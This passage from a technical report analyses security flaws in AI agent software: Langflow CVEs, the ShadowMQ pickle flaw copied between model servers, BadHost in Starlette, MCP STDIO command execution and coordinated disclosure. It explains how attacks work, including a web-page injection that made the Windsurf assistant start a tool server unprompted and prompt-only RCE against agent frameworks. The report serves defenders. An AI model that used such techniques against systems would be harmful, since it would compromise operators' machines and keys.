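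Langflow, an open-source visual builder for AI workflows, gives a clearer example. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, compares attacks on two Langflow flaws. CVE-2026-55255 (score 9.9) let a logged-in user run someone else's workflow if they had first obtained its identifier. CVE-2026-33017 (score 9.3) let anyone who could reach the server run code on it. Attackers had used the 9.3 flaw thousands of times before Sysdig saw the first known attack on the 9.9 flaw, on 25 June 2026. That attacker made two requests using the 9.9 flaw and put far more effort into the 9.3 flaw.

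On a server that one company runs for itself, the 9.3 flaw gives an attacker everything the 9.9 flaw does and more. The 9.9 flaw may be worse on a hosted service that sandboxes each customer's code separately, because it lets one customer use another's workflows and the keys stored in them. Scorers also disagree. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55255*, a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the 9.9 flaw a score of 8.4. Attackers may also begin to exploit a flaw they had neglected. CISA soon added the 9.9 flaw to the KEV catalog, according to Qualys' *CISA Warns About Langflow Authorization Bypass Vulnerability Exploitation (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026).

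### Advisories without a CVE identifier

A fifth of AI advisories (69) lack a CVE identifier, compared with 10% (98) of the 1,005 other advisories. A scanner that uses only CVE records would miss all 167. It might report no known flaws in an agent framework even though GitHub had published an advisory listing the faulty versions and the fix.

Safety's product is meant to fill this gap, but a company can fill it without buying anything. Every advisory in Costa's sample is already in GitHub's public database, which GitHub publishes in the OSV format, so a scanner that reads those files will find them. A scanner that only compares version numbers cannot detect whether an application uses the faulty part of a package, or whether the company's own code has a similar permission mistake.

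### How many flaws need the language model?

Costa's categories show what went wrong in the code but not whether a language model was involved in the attack. Two academic groups read the records one by one to find out.

*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, a paper by Shen, Dai and colleagues for the 2025 software engineering conference ASE, covers only agent applications. They searched GitHub, added projects from two curated lists, and kept the 50 with the most stars. They then gathered 221 flaws in these projects from CVE records, the projects' own advisories and public GitHub issues. Code injection was the most common kind, with 48 cases, followed by path traversal with 39 and faulty authentication or authorization with 35.

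The researchers assigned these categories by hand because the CWE labels in the records overlapped and were sometimes missing or wrong. One code injection flaw, for instance, was labeled as missing authorization. Costa's percentages rely on such labels, so they can only be approximate.

Shen and colleagues classified 82 of the 221 flaws (37%) as specific to agents, meaning that an attack had to involve the prompt, the model or the store of documents the agent searches. In 52 of these, a tool accepted the model's output as its arguments without proper checks. The largest group, 95 flaws, was in the user interface and had much the same causes as flaws in any other web application.

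That 37% is far above the 1.4% (41 of 2,888) that Ma and colleagues found, largely because their list of components from huntr includes general machine-learning and computing libraries. Of the 2,888 flaws, 2,772 had nothing to do with language models. The other 116 form a dataset called LiLCVE, and the 41 make up 35% of it. That is close to the 37% for agent applications, though partly by luck, because Shen and colleagues used a looser definition that also covers flaws in loading a hostile document. A third is a reasonable rough estimate of the share of flaws in agent software that involve the model or the material supplied to it.

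Of the 41 flaws, 20 let an attacker get the model to write code or a formula that the application then ran. Seven involved database queries written by the model, and another seven involved its choice of tools or arguments. The last seven arose when an application displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely. Just over half of the 41 were rated Critical. The 75 flaws in LiLCVE that did not need the model were mostly familiar types, such as path traversal and cross-site scripting.

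Repairs also look worse in the two studies than in Costa. Costa checked 261 advisories for the seven AI packages with the most advisories, and 96% named a fixed version. Shen and colleagues found that developers had done nothing about 62 of the 221 flaws in their study (28%), and that 43 of the 159 flaws developers had tried to fix remained exploitable. Much of the difference comes from the samples, because maintainers often publish an advisory only once they have a fix, whereas reports they ignored or rejected can stay visible in a project's public issues.

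Flaws that involve the model also take more work to repair. In LiLCVE, developers' fixes for these flaws changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for other flaws. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of coding agent and language model on the dataset. On average, the combinations repaired 26% of the flaws that involved the model and 37% of those that did not. The models ranged from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and newer ones would probably do better.

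One failed repair was in LlamaIndex, a framework that can turn a user's question into a database query. The coding agent blocked queries containing certain dangerous words, which also stopped harmless queries that included one of them. LlamaIndex's developers had instead set the database to reject the dangerous action, however the model worded the query.

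## How does a flaw pass from one project to others?

Several projects may have the same flaw because their developers made the same mistake separately, or because one project got it from another. A flaw usually passes between projects when a developer copies faulty code from another project or builds on a package that contains it. A flaw in a package can affect every application that uses the faulty part.

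Once someone has found a flaw, users of a shared package can install a corrected version, but each copy of the code needs its own repair. Common scanning tools are also much better at finding packages than copied code. ShadowMQ, a flaw that the security company Oligo described in November 2025, spread at least partly through code copied between model servers. BadHost, a flaw in Starlette, reached applications through that shared web library.

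### Pickle on an open socket

When a model server splits a model over several processes, those processes have to exchange Python objects, such as the list of requests to handle next. Several servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library that Python programs use through the PyZMQ package. In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) describes how Oligo, which sells software for monitoring running programs, noticed in 2024 that Meta's Llama Stack received such objects unsafely, and then found the same weakness in other servers.

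The weakness comes from pickle, which can store function calls as well as data. Python needs those calls because it cannot restore every object by copying values back into place. To store a date, for example, it records the name of the date class, the date's values, and an instruction to call the class with those values.

When Python loads a pickle, it will call almost any function named in it, including one that runs operating-system commands. Calling functions is part of how pickle works, so an attacker doesn't need to find a bug in it.

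PyZMQ's `recv_pyobj()` method makes this easy to do by accident. It waits for a message on a socket, the endpoint through which a program receives data, then passes the bytes to pickle and returns the resulting object. According to PyZMQ's documentation, the method is there for convenience and demonstration, and calling it means "explicitly trusting incoming messages with full arbitrary code execution".

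This may be acceptable between processes on one machine that already trust each other, but it becomes dangerous when the socket accepts network connections without authenticating the sender. A ZeroMQ socket requires no key unless the developer sets one up, and a developer can easily make it listen on all of the machine's network addresses. Anyone who can reach such a socket can send a pickle containing code that the server will run.

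Oligo searched the internet for the bytes that ZeroMQ sockets send when a connection starts and found thousands of open sockets. Lumelsky writes that some clearly belonged to production model servers, but does not give a number. Many programs unrelated to AI also use ZeroMQ, and the opening bytes do not show whether a program uses pickle, so the total is not a count of vulnerable servers.

### Who copied from whom

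The best-documented part of the story begins in June 2024, when *add shm broadcast* (youkaichao, 2024) gave vLLM a faster way to share Python objects between processes, using memory on the same machine. The change raised throughput by about 3.5%, from 32.76 to 33.91 requests a second. By version 0.5.2, vLLM's code for sharing objects had gained a trust boundary, because it also received objects from other machines, and it loaded them with pickle.

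NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* reproduces the maintainers' account of the flaw, which is much narrower than Oligo's. In the affected set-up, secondary machines connect to a primary machine and load the pickles it sends. Because the vulnerable program makes the connection, an attacker cannot simply send it a message, but would first have to take over the primary machine or redirect traffic on the local network. The flaw affects only vLLM's older V0 engine, which has been off by default since version 0.8.0, and only when operators split the model's calculations over several machines in a particular way, which the maintainers thought few people did.

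Lumelsky calls the vLLM flaw critical, but the severity ratings in the advisory from vLLM (2025) give a score of 8.0, which counts as "high". That seems about right for a flaw that lets an intruder move from one machine in a cluster to the rest but does not let them into the cluster.

Lumelsky found the same unsafe loading step in SGLang, another model server. The copying is clear in this case because SGLang's own developers began the vulnerable file with the comment "Adapted from vLLM".

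But some of SGLang's use of pickle probably did not come from that file. vLLM's code receives raw bytes and passes them to pickle itself, while SGLang also calls `recv_pyobj()` elsewhere. In April 2025, a developer named yhyang201 (2025) traced a memory problem to that call, and a colleague asked why pickle was allocating memory at all, but the fault they were examining was unrelated to the call's security risk.

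Lumelsky reports that Modular's developers borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang for Max Server, but does not show matching lines or a credit in the code. The last step, from SGLang to Modular, is therefore plausible but unproven.

The evidence of copying is weaker still for Meta's Llama Stack and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, because Lumelsky shows only that they followed a similar pattern. Two programmers sending Python objects through PyZMQ could both find `recv_pyobj()` and write nearly identical lines without seeing each other's work. Oligo found Meta's flaw first, but that does not mean Meta's code was the original. Lumelsky's closing explanation, "All because one project copied another's code", therefore goes further than the evidence.

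| Project | Evidence of copying | Repair, according to Lumelsky |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Similar pattern only | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | Source of SGLang's file | Made the unaffected V1 engine the default |
| SGLang | A comment in the file credits vLLM | Incomplete |
| Modular Max Server | Lumelsky reports borrowing from vLLM and SGLang | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Similar pattern only | Added a check on each message before loading it |
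| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None given | None by November 2025 |

### How BadHost made two parts of an application disagree

BadHost reached projects through Starlette, an installed dependency, rather than through copied code. Developers often installed Starlette without choosing it, because it is the base of FastAPI, a popular toolkit for building web services in Python.

Starlette's router, which decides what code to run, used the path exactly as it arrived. Applications sometimes need the full address, for instance to write a link, so Starlette also joined the Host header and the path into one string, then split that string back into parts.

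Punctuation marks show where the path of a web address begins and ends. A valid Host header cannot contain those marks, but Starlette did not check for them. If an attacker added them to the header, Starlette split the address it rebuilt from that header in the wrong places. Text from the header became the path, and the real path ended up in a part of the address that security checks usually ignore.

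Suppose an application has a protected page at `/admin` and a public one at `/health`:

```
Path as it arrived   ->  router          ->  runs the /admin code
Rebuilt address      ->  security check  ->  reads /health, asks for no login
```

The security check in this example is middleware, code that runs on every request before the page's own code. vLLM had a check of this kind, which required the operator's key only if the path in the rebuilt address began with `/v1`, the prefix for its main functions. The router still followed the real path, so an attacker who made the rebuilt path begin with something else could use those functions without a key.

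The mistake involved three pieces of software. The server that accepts network connections, such as uvicorn, passed on the Host header unchecked. Starlette used the header to rebuild the address, and the middleware's developer assumed the rebuilt path was the real one. X41 D-Sec's *BadHost CVE-2026-48710* describes each component as correct in isolation. That is rather generous to Starlette, since X41 D-Sec's own *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* notes that the web standard does not allow such headers. Starlette's maintainer, Trylesinski, instead blames how applications used the path and how people deployed them in *CVE-2026-48710*.

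### Which applications are exposed

An application is exposed only if its version of Starlette is older than 1.0.1, it uses the rebuilt address for a security decision, and a malformed header can reach it. OSV's *GHSA-86qp-5c8j-p5mr* (2026) lists every earlier version as affected, while X41 confirmed the flaw only from version 0.8.3 onward. The rest depends on the application's code and how its owner runs it:

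| Application using Starlette before 1.0.1 | Can BadHost bypass its access control? |
|---|---|
| Middleware checks the rebuilt path, and outsiders can connect directly | Yes |
| Middleware checks the rebuilt path, behind a proxy that rejects malformed Host headers | No, unless the application also accepts a host name from another header that the sender controls |
| Middleware checks the path as it arrived | No |
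| The login check is attached to the protected function, as with FastAPI's `Depends()` | No |
| vLLM with no key set | There is no key check to bypass |

According to X41's website, an application is protected if it sits behind a proxy, a program such as nginx that receives requests first and forwards them to the application. That protection can fail because proxies commonly pass on the original host name in a separate header, `X-Forwarded-Host`, and some applications use that header instead. X41 made its scanner try this header by default on 27 May 2026, after finding that some proxies rejected the scanner's first attempt. A company that relies on a proxy should therefore test the proxy and application together.

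Many of the services without a proxy are in laboratories, test systems and internal networks, where people start a model server quickly and connect to it directly. They may assume the network is safe, but anyone already inside it can exploit the flaw.

How easily an attacker can exploit an exposed application also depends on how its developer wrote the login check. Some middleware requires a login only for certain paths, so almost any other path will get through. Other middleware requires a login for everything except a list of public pages, so the attacker has to know one of those pages. Such a page is easy to find on MCP servers that support logins, because the MCP standard requires them to publish login instructions at addresses that anyone can open.

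The flaw most often affects access checks, but it can also expose private files. *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, by nic-lovin, who found the flaw independently of X41, shows an application that uses the rebuilt path to choose which file to open. An attacker could make that application return a file from elsewhere on the machine.

These conditions make the headline figures for BadHost hard to interpret. InfoQ's *BadHost Vulnerability Exposes AI Agents, Evaluators, and LLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Starlette is downloaded 325 million times a week, and X41 counts more than 400,000 projects on GitHub that depend on it. Both figures include applications that never use the rebuilt address for security. X41's automated search of popular projects found "several instances" of middleware that used it this way. X41 also lists Google's ADK-Python agent framework as potentially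 affected, but only if a developer adds custom login middleware.

The package is still very widely used, including outside AI. The CVE record for BadHost includes Red Hat's list of affected products, among them Satellite, a tool for managing large numbers of Linux machines.

### Repairing a package and repairing copies

Starlette's maintainers fixed BadHost in version 1.0.1. Applications that install that version get the new Host header check without changing their own code. OSTIF points out that thousands of projects would otherwise have had to protect themselves separately.

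In many companies, installing the new version takes more than one command because developers often ship an application in a container, a bundle that includes its own copy of every package it needs. Updating Starlette on the machine does not change the copy in the container, so someone has to rebuild the container and deploy it again. OSTIF warns that such bundles are common among tools for language models, and that the machine's package list will not show what they contain. Some projects also copy a package's source code into their own repository.

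Downstream developers can also remove the dangerous pattern themselves. GitLab lists vLLM 0.22.0 as the repaired version. According to *CVE-2026-48746*, a page on the vulnerability tracker vuln.today, vLLM's key check in that release reads the path as it arrived and no longer depends on Starlette rebuilding the address correctly.

Moving access checks away from the rebuilt address also protects them from any further mistakes in the code that rebuilds it. In June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-54282* (2026) recorded another flaw in how Starlette did this. Version 1.0.1 checked the Host header but not the path, so a malformed path could change the host name in the rebuilt address. The flaw works only with certain server programs and has a severity score of only 3.7, but users need Starlette 1.3.0 to fix it.

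No single release could fix ShadowMQ. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to msgpack. Both formats store only data, though a hostile message can still contain false values.

NVIDIA instead had TensorRT-LLM verify each message with an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and should load the message only if the two match. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but an intruder who steals it can send messages that pass the check. If the receiver still uses pickle to load those messages, the intruder can then run code on the receiving machine.

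vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the V0 engine because the change would have been "fairly invasive", and told anyone using the affected set-up to secure their network. Their advisory now lists 0.10.0 as the patched version. Neither that release nor the switch to the V1 engine changed anything in SGLang, whose developers had their own copy to repair. After two projects have edited their versions of a file for a year, a patch for one may not even fit the other.

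Developers who copy code can also miss warnings about it. Lumelsky complains that documentation rarely mentions the danger of methods such as `recv_pyobj()`. Since version 26.2.1, PyZMQ's documentation has discouraged using that method without authentication, but a developer who adapts a file from another model server may have no reason to read the documentation.

### Why dependency scanners find one and miss the other

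A dependency scanner, which compares an application's packages with a database of advisories, can easily find BadHost. It must also check indirect dependencies, because a developer who installed FastAPI may not know that Starlette came with it. The security company Corgea also recommends checking dependencies as well as source code, and reports that BadHost has since entered the KEV catalog.

The scanner compares only versions, so it will also raise some false alarms. For example, one record in GCVE lists the coding assistant aider under BadHost. This suggests that the aider package came with an affected version of Starlette, but does not show that anyone could attack aider through it.

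With copied code, scanners have the opposite problem and can miss a flaw that is present. OSV's machine-readable record of vLLM's pickle flaw lists only one package, `vllm`, from version 0.5.2 up to 0.10.0. If a company runs SGLang without vLLM, its scanner looks for advisories about `sglang`, so the vLLM record does not match even though both projects contain the same faulty lines. The flaw in Modular's Max Server has its own CVE identifier, so a scanner with that record can report it, but only because Oligo had already found the flaw there.

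Developers sometimes copy code to avoid a dependency. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.models.generation.sglang.sglang_copied_utils* documents functions that NVIDIA copied from SGLang 0.5.2 into NeMo RL, its software for training models, so that users would not have to install SGLang. One function uses a form of pickle to pass objects between processes. Nobody has reported this as a vulnerability, and it may be safe where NVIDIA uses it. But if someone found a flaw in the original functions, a scanner would not connect NeMo RL with SGLang. NVIDIA linked each function to its source, so a person could check them manually.

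Code-similarity search can find copies without such links. The tool breaks a known faulty function into small units, ignores details that programmers often change, such as spacing and variable names, and looks for other files that contain many of the same sequences of units. This should work well on a lightly edited copy like SGLang's. It may miss a thoroughly rewritten copy and would not reliably find the same mistake in independently written code. It can also flag copies that have already been repaired, because the rest of the function still matches.

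Detection rules search for the mistake itself, wherever the code came from. X41 published BadHost rules for Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep, a source-code scanner, matches patterns in the code's structure to find middleware that reads the rebuilt path. CodeQL turns a program into a searchable database, and its queries can follow a value from one function to another. A company can run either tool on its own private code, which public advisories don't cover. Neither can detect whether a proxy protects the deployed service, so X41 also offers a scanner that tests running services.

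Writing a good rule for ShadowMQ is harder. A rule that matches `recv_pyobj()` would find the call in Llama Stack but miss the file in vLLM, which calls pickle directly. A rule that matches every use of pickle would find both, but also many harmless uses, such as programs reading files they have just written. A more useful rule would use taint analysis, with data from a network socket as the source and pickle's loading function as the sink. Someone would still have to check each result for an HMAC or another form of authentication before calling it a vulnerability.

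## Why do separate projects make the same mistake?

Developers can repeat a flaw without copying code or sharing a faulty package. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, first published in April 2026, names 14 AI products that let unauthorized users start programs on the host machine. The developers had written separate code for different interfaces, but all of it used MCP's STDIO transport. No single package update removes the flaw, because each project has to decide who may use that transport.

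### From a settings page to remote code execution

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications support the STDIO transport whenever possible. With STDIO, the application starts each tool server itself, so its configuration must name the program to run and the arguments to pass to it. For the assistant that saved a summary in the project folder, the configuration would name the filesystem server as the program and that folder as an argument.

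The MCP library passes both to the operating system, which starts the program with the application's own permissions. The library tries to exchange MCP messages with the program only after it has started. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that if the program is not a tool server, the library returns an error only after the program has run.

This is safe while the operator writes the configuration, because the operator can already run any program on the machine. It stops being safe when a developer adds a web page where users can connect their own tools, and passes what they type to the library:

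```
# Fixed command: the operator chose it
start_tool_server(program = "notes-server", arguments = ["/srv/notes"])

# User-supplied command: whoever sent the request chose it
start_tool_server(program = request.program, arguments = request.arguments)
```

The library can't distinguish the two calls because it receives a program name and some arguments but no information about who wrote them. The second call allows remote code execution by anyone who can send the request.

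Passing the arguments separately, as in the repair for the invented `count_lines` tool, would not help here, because the attacker chooses the program itself. A better repair is to keep complete commands on the server and let users pick one by name:

```
approved = {"notes": ["notes-server", "/srv/notes"]}
start_tool_server(approved[request.tool_name])
```

Some applications could avoid launching programs. According to the July 2026 specification from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the same messages can travel over other channels, such as a local socket. An operator could start the tool server separately and connect the application to it, though the socket would need its own access control.

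LangChain's MCP adapters and FastMCP, two libraries that make MCP easier to use, pass the program name on unchanged, so an application built on either needs the same precautions. OX and Anthropic disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw in MCP. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite blames the applications that let untrusted input choose the command.

### OX Security's four groups

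OX sorted its findings by how an attacker could reach the launching step. Nine of the 14 products had a settings page or similar interface that accepted a command. Upsonic and Flowise also accepted commands but allowed only certain programs. This restriction was not enough because some permitted programs can run others.

The third group is coding assistants that can edit their own MCP configuration. A hidden instruction in a web page could make Windsurf, a commercial assistant, add a tool server and start it without asking the user. OX found that other assistants, including Cursor and Claude Code, required at least one approval first. Their makers did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability.

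In the last group, DocsGPT and Letta did not show users a STDIO option, but their servers still accepted one. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes a different fourth group, public directories of MCP servers. Nine of the 11 directories OX tried accepted its test entry. That problem is closer to a malicious package release, because the user installs a harmful tool server thinking it is a useful one.

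LiteLLM belongs to the first group. The gateway lets users register MCP servers, and it had two preview functions for testing a connection before saving it. According to GitLab, these functions required a valid API key but did not check the holder's role. An employee with the lowest level of access could therefore run commands on the machine that stores a company's keys for every model provider.

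Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) stress in *Security Update* that outsiders without a key could not exploit the flaw. They run LiteLLM and have an interest in reassuring its users, but GitLab's description agrees on this point. LiteLLM's developers added a list of permitted programs, which is checked when a user submits a configuration and again just before the program starts. The second check catches entries saved before the update. The preview functions now also require an administrator role. Like the lists in Upsonic and Flowise, LiteLLM's includes several programs meant to run other code, so the role check probably protects LiteLLM more than the list does.

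DocsGPT answers questions about a collection of documents. Its settings page offered only connections to tool servers already running elsewhere. But the developers had left in the server the STDIO code, which would start a program for anyone who sent a suitable request directly. Lusk had found the same gap behind the visual editors of other frameworks. According to MITRE's *Unauthenticated RCE in DocsGPT MCP STDIO Configuration* (2026), an attacker needed no account, and both the official website and privately run copies were vulnerable. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

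| Product | Who could reach the flaw | CVE identifier | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Anyone who could reach the server | None assigned | OX lists all versions as affected |
| GPT Researcher | Anyone who could reach the interface, or the author of a web page that its user opened | CVE-2025-65720 | No fix listed |
| LiteLLM | Anyone with a valid API key | CVE-2026-30623 and CVE-2026-42271 | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
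| Agent Zero | Anyone who could reach the interface | CVE-2026-30624 | No fix listed |
| LangBot | Any logged-in user | CVE-2026-54449 | No fix available in August 2026 |
| Fay | Anyone who could reach the interface | CVE-2026-30618 | No fix listed |
| Bisheng | Any registered user, with registration open to all | CVE-2026-33224, listed only as a candidate | Patched, according to OX |
| Jaaz | Anyone who could reach the server | CVE-2026-30616 | No fix listed |
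| Langchain-Chatchat | Anyone who could reach the interface | CVE-2026-30617 | No fix listed |
| Upsonic | Anyone able to define a task | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | Anyone able to add an MCP server | CVE-2026-40933 | Unclear |
| Windsurf | The author of a web page that the assistant read | CVE-2026-30615 | No fix listed |
| DocsGPT | Anyone who could reach the server | CVE-2026-26015 | Fixed in 0.16.0 |
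| Letta | Any logged-in user of the hosted service | None assigned | Fixed on the hosted service; OX lists all versions as affected |

"No fix listed" means that neither OX nor the CVE record lists a fixed version, but a maintainer may have fixed the flaw without updating either source. For Flowise, OX lists the affected versions as ">3.1.0", which may be a mistake for versions before 3.1.0.

OX's main post lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Jaaz and Bisheng, but its advisory lists CVE-2026-30616 for Jaaz. Tenable's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) confirms the advisory's number for Jaaz and rates the flaw 7.3, or "high", while OX rates it critical. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) lists Bisheng's number only as a candidate, so OX's count of ten CVEs seems to include one without a published record.

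Other records vary a good deal in quality. GCVE's *CVE-2026-30624* (2026) matches OX's account of Agent Zero, and NVD's *CVE-2026-30625 Detail* (2026) confirms that Upsonic's developers responded with a warning. OSV's *CVE-2026-54449* (2026) lists LangBot releases up to 4.10.7 as affected, while OX's list stops at 4.10.0. GPT Researcher has two records. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65720* (2026) covers an attack that begins when the user opens a malicious web page, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-37006* (2026), published in August, covers one in which an outsider contacts the server directly.

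The LiteLLM record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), is among the least useful. It appeared on 15 July, three months after OX's advisory, and lists the product and version as "n/a", so a scanner that relies on those fields can't match it. CISA scored the flaw 9.8 on the assumption that an attacker needs no privileges. Accounting for the API key an attacker needs would lower the score to 8.8, the same as LangBot's. The second identifier, CVE-2026-42271, covers the preview functions and entered the KEV catalog in June, according to a social media post reproduced by Intruder, a vulnerability tracker.

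Other researchers had noticed this kind of mistake before OX did. OX's advisory lists five related flaws that they had reported separately in 2025 and 2026, in products including LibreChat and Cursor. The mistake persisted after the publicity in April. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54149* (2026), a record from July, describes how a logged-in user of MaxKB, an assistant for businesses, could import a tool file that started a program on the server. The two parts of MaxKB that handled MCP connections did not check the transport type consistently.

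### Where the 150 million and the 200,000 come from

OX Security's headlines refer to 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The first number covers the MCP libraries for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, according to a page offering OX's full report, but OX does not explain how it calculated the total. OX's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* has 150 million in its title but "50M+" in its text.

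Many of those downloads can't be vulnerable in the way OX describes, because developers also download MCP libraries to build servers that neither start other tool servers nor have a setting where anyone could enter a command. Smimite checked one such server, which belongs to CISO Assistant, a tool for managing security compliance. That server uses FastMCP and the STDIO transport.

The other number is an extrapolation. According to the news article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX found about 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with the STDIO transport active and estimated the total from them. The total is almost 29 times the number found, and OX has not published a justification for that multiplier. An active transport is also a flaw only if an attacker can influence the command, and OX could not have confirmed that on thousands of strangers' servers without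 breaking into them.

OX's firmer evidence is on a smaller scale. It ran commands on six live services, and a search on Shodan, an index of machines connected to the internet, turned up more than 915 public copies of Langflow. The number open to attack may be lower, because some owners may have put a separate login in front of theirs.

### Running code without isolation

Agent developers were making a related mistake before MCP existed. When a user asks an assistant for the average of a spreadsheet column, the framework may have the model write a short Python program and then run it, because language models are unreliable at long sums. If the framework runs the program in its own process, the program can read the framework's files and keys. A user, or a hidden instruction in the spreadsheet, may then be able to get the model to write a harmful program.

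LLMSmith, an academic tool presented at the 2024 ACM security conference CCS, looked for this mistake. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes it as a static analyser for RCE flaws. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) summarises its early results, which included 13 flaws in six frameworks. Twelve allowed RCE and one let an attacker read or write files. The researchers also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 to RCE and one to SQL injection, in which an attacker alters a database query. They could carry out the attacks using only prompts.

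The danger was public knowledge by the end of 2023, but developers kept making the same mistake. It accounts for about half of the model-dependent flaws that Ma and colleagues collected. Users can also write the code directly. Before version 2.6.0, Bisheng let any logged-in user submit Python for a workflow step and ran it on the server without a sandbox, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-82278*. This flaw is in a different part of Bisheng from the MCP settings in OX's advisory, so fixing one would not have fixed the other.

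The usual fix is to run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no keys and no access to the internal network. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data but notes that an attacker could still use the machine's computing power, for instance to mine cryptocurrency. Some developers instead check each command before it runs. In a June 2026 survey, the security firm Adversa AI found these checks inadequate in ten of eleven open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

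### Servers that ask for no password

Many projects also leave authentication off by default. MCP Connect, which makes local tool servers available over the web, accepts requests from anybody unless its operator sets a secret token, and a new installation has none. GitLab's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026) records that a request without a token could start any program on the machine. Anyone who could reach a default installation over the network could therefore take control of the machine.

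A safer default takes the developer little work. The program can require a token to start, or generate one during installation. It can also accept connections only from its own machine until the operator changes that setting.

Few MCP servers seem to take such precautions. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined more than 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories for the security company Trend Micro. They report that most of the servers have no authentication or permission checks of their own, and they did not count this as a vulnerability. That is defensible for a server that only a local program can contact, but not for one that listens on a network.

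### Which explanations have evidence?

Convenient defaults are the best-supported explanation, because in some cases the default is itself the flaw. A new copy of MCP Connect was open to strangers by default. Langflow gave a session token to any visitor who requested one, so its login did not keep anyone out. Convenience can also create risk in desktop applications. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal to change the standard, warns that one-click installation can run a command the user has never seen, but it does not measure how often this causes harm.

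Developers also build prototypes for their own laptops, and someone later puts them online. This would explain why a settings page that runs commands seemed acceptable, since the only expected user owned the machine. Langflow is the clearest example. OX describes it as designed for local use but found hundreds of copies on the internet. However, GPT Researcher could be attacked even on a laptop, through a web page open in its owner's browser. The explanation also doesn't fit LiteLLM, which companies run as a shared service with user accounts. Its developers had anticipated other users but forgot to check their roles in two places.

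Some developers may have learned the unsafe pattern from the same examples, but there is little direct evidence of this. OX traced the user's input in Langflow, LangBot, Fay and Bisheng to the same part of Anthropic's Python library, which takes a program name and a list of arguments. A developer who builds a settings page around that function will naturally include a field for the program name and another for the arguments. The library's design could therefore have led the projects to the same mistake without a common tutorial. Showing that the developers learned from the same examples would require finding distinctive lines or comments in several projects, like the credit to vLLM in SGLang's file.

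Many people suspect AI-written code is to blame, and Oliveira and Fiser tried to test this. They had one language model search the repositories for flaws and review its own findings, which left about 15,000. A second model reviewed a random sample of 2,287 and kept 438. Oliveira and Fiser checked those by hand and found that only 93 were real and exploitable. Of the 68 repositories containing these flaws, 42.6% showed signs of AI-written code, compared with an estimate of at least 20% for all repositories.

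The signs were habits such as emoji in the source code, decorative boxes and excessive error handling. People write that way too, and the 20% depends heavily on the criterion used. Counting files with more than ten error-handling blocks gives 8.3% of repositories, while counting unused imports gives 50.3%. Larger projects also have more code in which both these habits and flaws can appear, so project size alone could explain some of the difference.

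The researchers' other measure gives the opposite result. GitHub recorded activity by AI coding bots in 8.3% of all the repositories but in only two of the 68 vulnerable ones (3%), where the overall rate would predict five or six. In one of those two, bots accounted for five of the 13,936 recorded events. The measure also misses code that developers paste in from a model under their own names. Neither measure is good enough to show whether AI-written code has made these mistakes more common. Such code cannot be the only cause, because LLMSmith found unsafe code execution in agent frameworks in 2023, when developers still wrote most of their code by hand.

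## How does a private report become a fix and a public advisory?

A researcher who finds one of these mistakes can rarely repair it for anyone else, because only the maintainers can change the official code and release it. Publishing the details at once would help attackers at least as much as users. In coordinated disclosure, everyone who knows of the flaw therefore keeps quiet for an agreed period, the embargo, while the maintainers prepare a fix. For a flaw in a single project, there are usually nine steps:

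| Step | What happens | Who can stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a contact | The reporter looks for a private form or address | Maintainers who have published neither |
| Private report | The reporter describes the flaw, the version and a way to reproduce it | A reporter who leaves out details |
| Acknowledgement | A maintainer confirms that the report has arrived | Maintainers who are away or swamped with poor reports |
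| Reproduction | A maintainer makes the flaw occur on a test machine | Either side, if their set-ups differ |
| Private patch | Maintainers write and test a fix out of public view | Maintainers, or an upstream project whose code is at fault |
| CVE request | Someone asks a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for an identifier | The CNA, or maintainers who never ask |
| Release | A maintainer publishes a fixed version | Whoever holds the password for the package index |
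| Advisory | The maintainers announce the affected and fixed versions | Maintainers who would rather not draw attention to the flaw |
| Credit | The advisory names the finder | Maintainers, or a finder who wants to stay anonymous |

The order of these steps varies, and the CVE identifier often comes late. In version 2026.5.12, numbered by date, OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw that could send an operator's keys to a stranger's server. Cybersecurity Help's *Information disclosure in OpenClaw* (2026) listed what appears to be the same flaw on 29 May, without a CVE identifier. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53840* (2026), the CVE was published on 16 June, five weeks after the date in the version number.

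### Making contact and preparing the fix

People reporting a vulnerability usually look first for SECURITY.md, the file in which maintainers explain where to send reports and which versions they still fix. GitHub displays it under the project's "Security" tab. Although the file takes only minutes to write, most of the projects in the Ada Logics review had no security policy that listed a contact.

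GitHub also offers a private reporting form, but maintainers of a public project have to switch it on. Each report becomes a draft advisory that only the reporter and the maintainers can read. They can discuss the flaw there and open a temporary private copy of the code to work on the fix. GitHub keeps automated testing services out of the private copy to prevent leaks, so maintainers have to run their tests by hand, and a small project may be tempted to fix the flaw publicly instead.

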